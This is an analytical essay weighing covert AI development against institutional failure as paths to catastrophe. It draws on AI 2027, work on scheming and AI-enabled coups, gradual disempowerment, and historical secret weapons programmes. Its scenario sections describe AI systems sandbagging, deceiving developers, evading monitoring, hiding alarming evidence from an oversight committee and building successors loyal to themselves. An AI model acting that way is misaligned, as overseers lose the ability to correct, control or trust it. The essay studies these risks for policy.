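# How realistic are covert AI development and institutional failure as pathways to AI catastrophe?

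## Secret development and failed oversight: the question and its terms

Covert AI development and institutional failure are two routes by which, on some accounts, advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Covert development means building or substantially improving an AI system while hiding its existence, scale or abilities from those entitled to check it. Institutional failure means that a body responsible for preventing harm, such as a company board, an auditor or a regulator, does not prevent it, although it had or could have had the information and power to do so. The two overlap, since good concealment can make an overseer fail. But an overseer can also fail when it has all the facts, and which of these dangers is more realistic matters a good deal for policy.

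"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of harm. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers reproduced by AGORA, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Many researchers mean something far larger. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that experts disagree about whether outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible.

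### How a frontier model is made, and what shows from outside

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The California law sets a specific threshold, counting a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its training, including later refinements, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had used about five times that many.

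Calculation on this scale takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Analysts total the compute of different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

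Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of making a model. Staff first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips then run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from the data. This produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Post-training refines the model with further examples and feedback, and needs less compute but a lot of skilled labour. The developer then connects the model to other software and puts it to use, often internally at first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The developer may release the system to customers later or not at all.

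The training run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at roughly 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A secret project that starts from scratch therefore has much more to hide than one run. A project that copies methods proven elsewhere might need fewer experiments, although three companies are too few to settle that.

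Several of these ingredients leave traces. Chips can be traced because so few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms produce the fast memory those chips need. Even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Electricity use is even harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, though it adds that a state might generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale. Nearly all the power turns into heat, and cooling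 equipment is visible in satellite images. Any of the people involved may also talk to a journalist, a foreign spy or a friend.

Large data centres are harder to hide than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre with around 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size, while one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with air conditioning like that on many commercial buildings. Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies the growing success of this technique as a problem for inspectors. Outsiders are good at finding large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project, which relies largely on satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is unmapped, but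 not necessarily hidden.

These traces reveal a building but very little about the model inside it. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. One such run could go unnoticed in a data centre whose location is publicly known. A company can deploy a model internally without a new building or an announcement, and a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without needing the chips or power to train it. The physical evidence is therefore strongest during construction and training, and weakest once there is a finished model that could do harm.

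### Secret from whom?

Secrecy is always secrecy from somebody, and three kinds come up in discussions of AI risk.

A state may hide an AI project from other states. To do so, it has to evade foreign intelligence services and satellites, which is mostly a physical problem because it must conceal chips, power use and buildings, and keep its workforce quiet. The state's own ministers may know everything, so domestic oversight could work properly while other states know nothing about the project. Other states have little formal right to inspect, because the agreements that would grant that right are still proposals.

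A company that hides a model, or an incident, from the public and the government has an easier task, because it can leave its data centres in plain view and withhold only information. Bengio and colleagues list examples of what developers know and outsiders do not, including what data went into training, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this secrecy is lawful and has ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing theft. The California law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to third parties. For risks from internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts these from public-records requests. A model can therefore be unknown to the public while a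 state office has at least an outline of its risks. Calling that covert development would stretch the term, but concealing a reportable accident from the same office would be different.

Finally, an insider may hide their actions from the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from an organisation that tests AI models, warns that employees could misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a more elaborate version, in which someone builds AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and argues that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. The insider does not need a hidden data centre, because the company has already paid for the chips and electricity.

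An AI system can also take the insider's role. The California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

Methods that detect one kind of secrecy don't necessarily detect another. For example, satellites can't identify a disloyal engineer, and a company's access logs can't reveal a foreign government's bunker. Any argument that secret AI is easy or hard to catch therefore needs to specify who is hiding what from whom.

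### What the covert path needs

Covert development can end in catastrophe only if four conditions are met: someone has a motive for secrecy, they have enough compute and talent, the concealment lasts until it is too late for others to respond, and the result is dangerous.

Motives for secret development are easy to find. A state may expect rivals to sabotage a project they know about. Stix and colleagues argue that a company may come to gain more from using its best models for its own research than from selling access to them. Keeping a model internal also denies it to competitors. The actors differ most in their access to compute and talent. A leading company already has both, an insider uses the organization's, and a state outside the small group of AI powers would have to assemble them without being noticed.

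The condition about time receives less attention than it should. Concealment only has to last until a response would no longer work. For a state that builds a large site, this means years. According to Epoch AI, the biggest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation when nobody is hiding them. Training adds to that, although Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that already has its data centres might need to keep its work secret for only a few months. The time needed also depends on how quickly a regulator can respond. If it takes a year to act, the developer has another year after the secret comes out.

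Whether an AI system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is secret. One danger is that people use an obedient system to do harm. The other is loss of control, where a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Definitions of loss of control vary. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the term when developers can "no longer reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour, which, read literally, could include fairly minor misbehaviour. The definition relevant to catastrophe is the stricter one used by Bengio and colleagues, who reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

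Bengio and colleagues name three factors, none of them secrecy, that would allow such a scenario: a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, which came largely from artificial test settings, and they stress that it is not an estimate of probability. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and models have become much more capable since.

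### The four steps of oversight

Preventing harm takes four steps. Someone notices a danger and reports it to a person with power, that person decides to act, and somebody enforces the decision in time.

Suppose a mechanic at a bus depot finds one evening that the brakes on a bus have worn through. She tells the depot manager, who can take vehicles off the road. He decides to keep the bus in and removes its key from the board before the first driver arrives at five. This process can fail at any step. The mechanic might skip the inspection, or find the fault but mention it only to a colleague who can do nothing about it. The manager might hear of the fault but let the bus run for one more day because of the timetable, or he might give the right order at six, an hour after the bus has left. In each case the passengers ride with bad brakes, but an inquiry would blame different people and recommend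 different remedies.

A chain of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable, because every step has to work. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the whole chain works is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Adding a second, equally reliable and independent chain would raise the chance that at least one works to about 88%. For AI, however, that independence is doubtful. If a board, an outside auditor and a regulator all rely on what the same company chooses to tell them, a single concealment defeats all three checks.

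Proposals for governing AI tend to concentrate on the early steps. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which describes a hypothetical US government project to develop human-level AI, would require reports at regular intervals and whenever compute passes set thresholds. These reports help inform people with power, who must still decide what to do. Koopmanschap and Barten state explicitly that their analysis ends with detection and leaves open how to respond.

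Whether enforcement comes "in time" also depends on the risk. METR points out that a company can end the risks from using a model by no longer using it, but stopping training does not remove the risk that somebody steals a model that already exists. If theft is the danger, an order that arrives after training may be too late.

Covert development mainly hinders noticing and reporting. Institutional failure can happen at any of the four steps, and is easiest to recognise when the people responsible knew of the danger but acted too late or not at all. Some cases fall between the two, where an overseer did not know of the danger but could have found out by asking.

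### Possible, likely, necessary

People often conflate three claims about secrecy that need different evidence: that a dangerous AI project could stay secret, that one probably will, and that a catastrophe would require secrecy.

Whether AI can be developed in secret depends partly on engineering. Relevant evidence includes the size of the smallest data centre detectable from satellite images and power records, the number of chips with no traceable owner, and past programmes of similar size that stayed hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an adversary works to conceal them. This finding is not evidence that such a site exists.

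Showing that secrecy is likely would require evidence about who has a motive strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks, how often states and companies in a similar position have chosen to hide things, and how long they kept them hidden. The historical record contains only the secrets that came out, so a list of exposed programmes will make detection look more dependable than it was. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, by treating every untraced chip as part of a hidden cluster.

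The claim that catastrophe requires secrecy is much stronger, and a single credible route to disaster in full public view would refute it. Bengio and colleagues describe one candidate, which they call passive loss of control: societies hand over so many important decisions to AI systems that humans gradually lose control, without any hidden project. METR holds that secret development makes the dangers of unreleased models worse, which is a reason to oppose secrecy but doesn't show that catastrophe requires it. Defenders of the stronger claim would have to show that boards, regulators and governments, once they learn of a serious danger, nearly always decide to act and manage to do so in time, which is a rather hopeful view of those institutions.

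## Which catastrophe scenarios depend on secrecy

Published accounts of AI catastrophe vary in how much they involve concealment. A company may hide a model from the public, a model may hide its aims from the company, or the whole disaster may happen in the open. One way to test how much the secrecy matters is to ask whether the harm would still follow if all the people in the story published everything they knew. This would not expose an AI system that was working against its developers without any human knowing, because no human could publish the fact.

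### A secret project that comes to light

In *AI 2027*, the most detailed of these accounts, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to automate AI research. They offer the story as their best guess at one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

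Serious secrecy starts in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and evade detection if it escaped. The company keeps the model in-house. Only the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and some Chinese spies know what it can do. China, the rival OpenBrain fears most, steals the weights the next month, while the American public and allied governments remain uninformed. British officials don't know about the model because OpenBrain promised to share its models with them before deployment, but counts only outside release as deployment. By early summer, the project has also sidelined or fired some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

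Even so, the secrets don't last. In July OpenBrain announces that it has built human-level AI and releases a smaller version of its third model, which an outside evaluator has found alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through designing a bioweapon. Agent-4, the model that leads to disaster, appears in September, and newspapers are reporting on it by October.

Tests turn up warning signs about Agent-4. It does better on some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as though it had been trying to do badly. Probes of its internal activity pick up frequent thoughts about deception and takeover. Researchers write a memo, a whistleblower passes it to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. The government and the company then set up a joint Oversight Committee with the power to act, and the worried researchers put their case to it in person.

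AI 2027 has two endings, which split at the committee's decision. In the race ending, the members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, since the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead them to vote 6–4 the other way, and after a closer investigation the company shuts Agent-4 down. A switch by two members is enough to change the outcome, and the public knows the same facts in both endings.

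Publishing what people knew therefore wouldn't prevent this catastrophe. The committee lacks proof of Agent-4's aims, and after the vote it is less likely to get any, because the successor, Agent-5, works out which evidence would alarm the members and keeps it from them. Proof would probably have changed the vote, since in the slowdown ending the company's leaders act once investigators show that Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries.

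Both votes in AI 2027 are invented, so they can't show how a real committee would decide. The story is more useful as an illustration of what informed officials might do with their time. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department in February, eight months before the leak. The officials spend most of those months on security and on staying ahead of China. An earlier leak would have given the public more time to press for something else.

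*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the same project, starts with OpenBrain only a month ahead of two American rivals, to reflect how several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Secrecy matters less in this scenario, because hiding one company's best model does little to hide what AI can do. But the leader would lose its place within weeks if it paused, so a vote to stop would be even harder to win.

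### Systems that hide their aims

Stix and colleagues describe a similar danger, "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Nobody leaks anything because nobody knows what the system is doing. In their example, a company gives a system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two thirds, and the impressed staff give it more resources and freedom. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Quietly working around them improves its results, which earns it rewards, and evasion becomes a habit. Eventually it spreads so far through the company's computers, perhaps including those that monitor it, that staff may be unable to regain control.

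Faster progress would make this harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If AI systems doing research raised that factor to nine, a year's progress would take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it halves the time needed.) Because the gains come from software, the company would not need to buy more chips or put up a building that a satellite could photograph. The figures are only an illustration, and a doubling of speed is not explosive growth. The worry is that the process repeats, with each new system speeding up work on the next and leaving people less time to test it.

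Here the system hides its scheming from the company itself. If the company published all it knew, outsiders would learn that it had handed much of its research to an AI system, how much freedom the system had, and which tests staff had skipped, but not that the system was scheming. They might still be able to find out. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside specialists, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory stories. That is fiction too, but it is plausible that giving more people access would make it more likely that somebody notices. *AI 2027* also calls it very plausible that a system like Agent-4 would not be caught at all.

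A system can also hide its aims while millions of people use it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an influential early essay on AI risk, argues that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would perform well in training because that is how they gain influence. At first they would be useful and appear harmless, and companies, police forces and armies would come to depend on them. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then cause a few automated systems to stop behaving as intended, setting off failures in others until people could no longer recover.

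Christiano expects people to understand this danger in general terms beforehand. But they can't easily measure it, and reducing it may be expensive, so they may not respond until they get a clear warning. He adds that a society good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized one to learn from.

In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely risk scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. This could happen without any company concealing a model or anyone deceiving the public. An official could have every relevant document and still not understand what it meant.

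### People who hide whom a system obeys

A coup normally needs soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. A head of state might openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A few people at a company might keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Or someone might give a model a secret loyalty that tests don't detect and that the model might pass on to models it helps build.

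A plan to give an AI system a secret loyalty would very likely fail if the loyalty became public. If an army knew that its drones took orders from a company's chief executive, it would refuse to deploy them. The loyalty has to stay hidden from the company's own testers, its customers and any auditor from training until important institutions depend on the system. A president who already commands the army needs much less secrecy. He could announce that military AI answers to him and challenge the courts to object, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone was willing and able to stop him.

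At least one model has had a small, crude built-in bias towards particular people. Stix and colleagues cite reports, apparently confirmed by an xAI engineer, that the company's Grok 3 chatbot at one point had instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This line of plain text in the model's standing instructions was soon discovered. The quick discovery is only mildly reassuring, because a loyalty trained into the weights would leave no such line to read.

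*AI 2027* gives some reasons why insiders might not try to make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. In its slowdown ending, several leaders are tempted to, but none does. Some have scruples. Others fear that their allies would lose their nerve, that the AI might betray them, or that they would have to deceive the team working to keep everyone alive. By then the company has also switched to models whose reasoning humans can read, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. Some of these deterrents would weaken if one person could create such a loyalty alone.

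Stix and colleagues also consider a whole company that gathers power unobserved as its internal AI workforce rapidly improves, until the company can outcompete human businesses in almost any sector. Only the preparation can be secret, because once the company takes over one industry after another, its competitors' accounts will show their losses. Making the preparation public would let regulators start earlier. But Stix and colleagues also argue that the company could make decisions faster than regulators can investigate them, and that unions would have little leverage over a workforce of machines. These problems would remain even if everything were public. A political plot by an executive and a few trusted researchers, which they treat as a further danger, would be much easier to stop once people knew about it.

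### Disaster in the open

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if AI improves steadily and no system ever makes a bid for power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. If machines can do the work more cheaply, people lose both their wages and much of their leverage. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. They argue that humans might eventually lack the resources even to feed themselves.

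Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human oversight loses ground to one that hands decisions to AI, and the same holds for other institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice this and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one area spreads to others. For example, a state may try to protect human workers, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. In the milder version of the scenario, people may also feel little loss as their influence shrinks, because the economy is booming and they live comfortably on dividends or state benefits.

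Christiano told an earlier version of this story in the other half of his essay. Machine learning works well for goals that people can measure, and these tend to differ from what people want. A police force may want less crime but measure reported crime. With enough automated trial and error, it could start suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. This involves some concealment, though nobody has to plan it. Many people would sense that something was wrong, and some countries might slow down, but they would then fall behind economically and militarily. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

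It is hard to say which institution fails in these scenarios, because no existing body is responsible for preserving human influence over the economy. No single official could receive the report or give the order to stop. The scenarios therefore don't fit neatly under institutional failure, and better reporting would not help much.

Gradual scenarios are weakest in assuming that the public would stay passive as society slides towards catastrophe. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest, political conflict and a change in how people see the technology. This is a persuasive criticism of the idea that current trends will simply continue. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but they can't show that it would. Jedlička's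 argument makes the outcome less predictable, but it leaves open whether the opposition would win. It also makes openness more important than one might expect, because people can only oppose changes they can see.

Only *AI 2027* gives dates for its secrets. For the other accounts, the table shows how long the concealment would have to last.

| Scenario | What is hidden, and from whom | For how long | Who fails | If people published all they knew |
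|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The best models, from the public and allies; Agent-4's aims, from all humans | Models: at most nine months. Aims: until 2030 | The Oversight Committee, which votes to continue | Harm still follows |
| Stix and colleagues: scheming system | The system's aims, from its developer | Until staff can no longer remove it | The company's monitoring | Harm could follow, but outsiders might spot the problem |
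| Stix and colleagues: company gathers power | Internal progress, from the state and rivals | Until the company uses its power | The board and regulators | Economic dominance could follow; a coup is much less likely |
| *AI-enabled coups*: secret loyalty | Whom the system obeys, from colleagues, buyers and the state | Until institutions depend on the system | Testers, auditors and buyers | Harm very unlikely |
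| Kulveit and colleagues | Nothing | No secrecy needed | Governments, markets and voters, none of them in charge of the problem | Harm still follows |
| Christiano: measurable goals | Nothing at first; later, automated institutions hide their own failures | No secrecy needed at the start | Firms, police and lawmakers | Harm still follows |
| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | The systems' aims, from everyone | Until a crisis | Developers' tests, and governments that find prevention too costly | Harm still follows |

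### Do these stories need too many silent people?

A sceptic may object that these scenarios are unlikely because hundreds of people would have to keep quiet about a danger to their own families, and then a board, a regulator, a legislature and a president would all have to fail, one after another. The argument that so many people would not stay silent is stronger than the argument that so many failures would be an unlikely coincidence.

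Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1% chance per month of telling a journalist or an official. The chance that 300 insiders all stay silent for even one month is about 5%, while the chance that five insiders all stay silent for nine months is about 64%. A secret that a company's whole staff must keep is therefore fragile, though a handful of people may be able to keep one. *AI 2027* is consistent with this, since somebody leaks the memo within weeks. The coup scenarios need fewer people to keep quiet because AI does the work of accomplices, and a scheming AI system doesn't need any human to keep quiet.

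The claim about coincidence depends on the failures being independent. Suppose four bodies could each stop a dangerous project, and each fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, of cases. Now suppose each body fails 90% of the time in the quarter of cases where competition is intense, and 10% of the time in the rest. Each body still fails 30% of the time overall, but all four now fail together in about 16% of cases, about twenty times as often.

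Competition has this effect in most of the scenarios. The main argument before the Oversight Committee is that DeepCent is two months behind. Later China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the President turns them down because America is winning. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down firms, governments and cultures. The pressure is visible in the real industry too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" while raising serious unresolved safety questions about AI that helps to build more powerful successors. Two days later the company revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The warning and the model's existence were both public, and the race went on. This shows that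 a company can announce a danger and carry on, though not that regulators or boards would fail in an emergency.

Competition can also help overseers. In *AI 2027*, the companies that have fallen behind lobby for immediate regulation of the leader, but they start too late. Real rivals have the same incentive to expose one another, and they understand the technology better than most officials do. Estimating how strongly failures are correlated requires evidence rather than invented percentages.

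Several institutions can also fail at once because they rely on the same AI for advice. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are all consulting Agent-5 by the end of 2027, often for hours a day. They are supposed to check both one another and Agent-5, but they all get their information from Agent-5.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger sceptical case than one based on how many people would have to keep a secret. They argue that powerful technologies change the world over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly, and that people will want a system to prove itself in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If so, dangerous failures should first appear on a small scale, and overseers will have many chances to respond.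 One missed warning would matter less, because a catastrophe would require a long run of them.

This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which society hands over control within months, but it is weaker in two situations. A scheming system may perform very well in minor tasks to gain trust, as Agent-4 does, so a clean record would not distinguish it from a safe one. And a company that uses a model for its own research doesn't have to wait for customers, hospitals or armies to adopt it. A central question is therefore whether automated research inside a company can produce something dangerous before slow outside adoption reveals the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can, while Stix and colleagues think it plausible.

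A story with many steps is also less likely than the general kind of event it illustrates. Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. A commenter on his essay argued that no single scenario covers most of the risk, and listed other routes to disaster, including AI-driven propaganda and economies that merge under a single AI. Rejecting the exact plot of *AI 2027* does not rule out those alternatives. But each still needs its own argument, because the combined probability of many very improbable routes can be very small.

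### Where secrecy is essential and where it makes things worse

Only the scenarios involving secret loyalties or private preparation for a coup depend on people hiding something. An accomplice who reports the plot, or an inspection in the right place, could be enough to stop it, provided the plotters do not yet control the people who would have to respond. But secrecy is necessary for only one way of seizing power, since a leader with enough support can attempt it openly.

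Secrecy about AI development makes the race in *AI 2027* and the automated research that Stix and colleagues describe more dangerous, because it gives outsiders less time to respond and leaves fewer people looking for signs that a system is scheming. But both scenarios depend more on what the AI system itself hides, so a company's account of its system could be honest and still wrong. Disclosure rules would therefore help most if they gave outside specialists enough access to test the system themselves.

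The gradual scenarios do not depend on secrecy. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to doubt that they would unfold as smoothly as described, but it does not imply that they would require secrecy.

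## Three secret state programmes and how they came to light

States have kept large weapons programmes secret before, and those cases give some indication of how long an AI project might stay hidden. For the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's uranium enrichment plants, there is enough evidence to date when rivals suspected something, when they had proof, and when they acted. Years often passed between one date and the next.

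### The Manhattan Project

The US Army built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from a once-secret personnel report that the project grew from little more than theory in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees 22 months later. Turnover was so high that about half a million people had worked on it by the end of the war. It cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of American war spending.

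With that many people involved, the project leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes an official history in which the project's security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people. Most of these leaks were careless. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Despite the leaks, Germany and Japan learned nothing beyond rumours.

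The Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned much more. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, dates the first report that Soviet intelligence received to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the project. In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young physicist who had seen no stolen papers, warned Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists were suddenly publishing much less on nuclear fission. The best information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who began passing on British research in late 1941 and later sent detailed bomb designs from Los Alamos. A second physicist there, Theodore Hall, also volunteered his help, and neither man knew about the other. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb almost identical to the first American one.

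The project therefore stayed secret from the wartime enemies for as long as it had to. Soviet leaders did find out, and they used what they learned to build their own bomb. OSTI estimates that spying saved them at least 12 to 18 months. A government that discovers a rival's secret AI project might also copy it rather than try to stop it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. Britain's draft had included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out, according to University of Maryland (2013) presentation slides on the history of the Soviet programme. At about the same time, Soviet leaders were preparing to expand their existing programme with genetic engineering, a decision that Zilinskas (2016) dates to between 1969 and 1971 in *The Soviet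 Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at military sites, and cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, put its staff at about 32,000 in his testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), but his total for the whole programme, over 60,000, is close to Davis's.

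Few of these people officially knew what the work was for. Some heard it was civilian, others that it was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know the full truth, though one senior scientist said the truth was childishly easy to guess. Western governments also made concealment easier. Davis writes that they closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire after the treaty. A senior British official, he adds, still called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979.

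In April of that year, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the accident came to light. In October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumours of an accident. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. By 1980 the CIA considered the evidence circumstantial but compelling, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

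The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the facts supported the Soviet explanation. Foreigners could not enter Sverdlovsk to check. Meselson changed his mind after he got there in 1992, 13 years after the leak. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and a year later his team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

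Proof of the wider programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. Britain and the United States waited until May 1990 to protest, and did so privately. The University of Maryland slides suggest that the two governments did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already in political trouble.

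*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to reconstruct the Soviet side. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed being slightly more open about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials, and the ministry backed down. The day after the Western protest, a Politburo member sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. That August the foreign minister assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts toured some of the sites in January 1991, while Soviet staff hid what they could.

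Russian President Boris Yeltsin privately admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992, banned the work in April and spoke about it publicly in May. The ban was hard to verify because the military's own institutes had still not let inspectors in by 1998.

Concealment explains most of the ten years that passed between the first reports from Sverdlovsk and Pasechnik's defection. After he defected, two governments had a first-hand witness and the means to complain, but they took another seven months to protest because they had other priorities.

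### Natanz and Fordow

Iran kept its enrichment plants secret for a much shorter time. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium to make reactor fuel or, at higher levels, bombs. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak and buying equipment through front companies. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) write that the news led to one of the most intensive inspections in the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices nuclear agreements.

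US agencies had already suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since about late 2001, based on images and purchasing data, according to reporting cited by the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). They gave the IAEA its exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the exiles spoke. The exiles added publicity, which made the matter much harder to handle quietly.

Officials told Fox News that the agencies then looked for a second plant and noticed digging in a mountain near the city of Qom, at the site called Fordow. In the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, officials say they had known of the site for several years but had high confidence in its purpose only from early 2009. A sceptical article, IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009), argues that the agencies had no evidence of enrichment there until early 2009. These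 accounts are compatible, since a satellite can photograph a tunnel entrance without showing what the tunnel is for.

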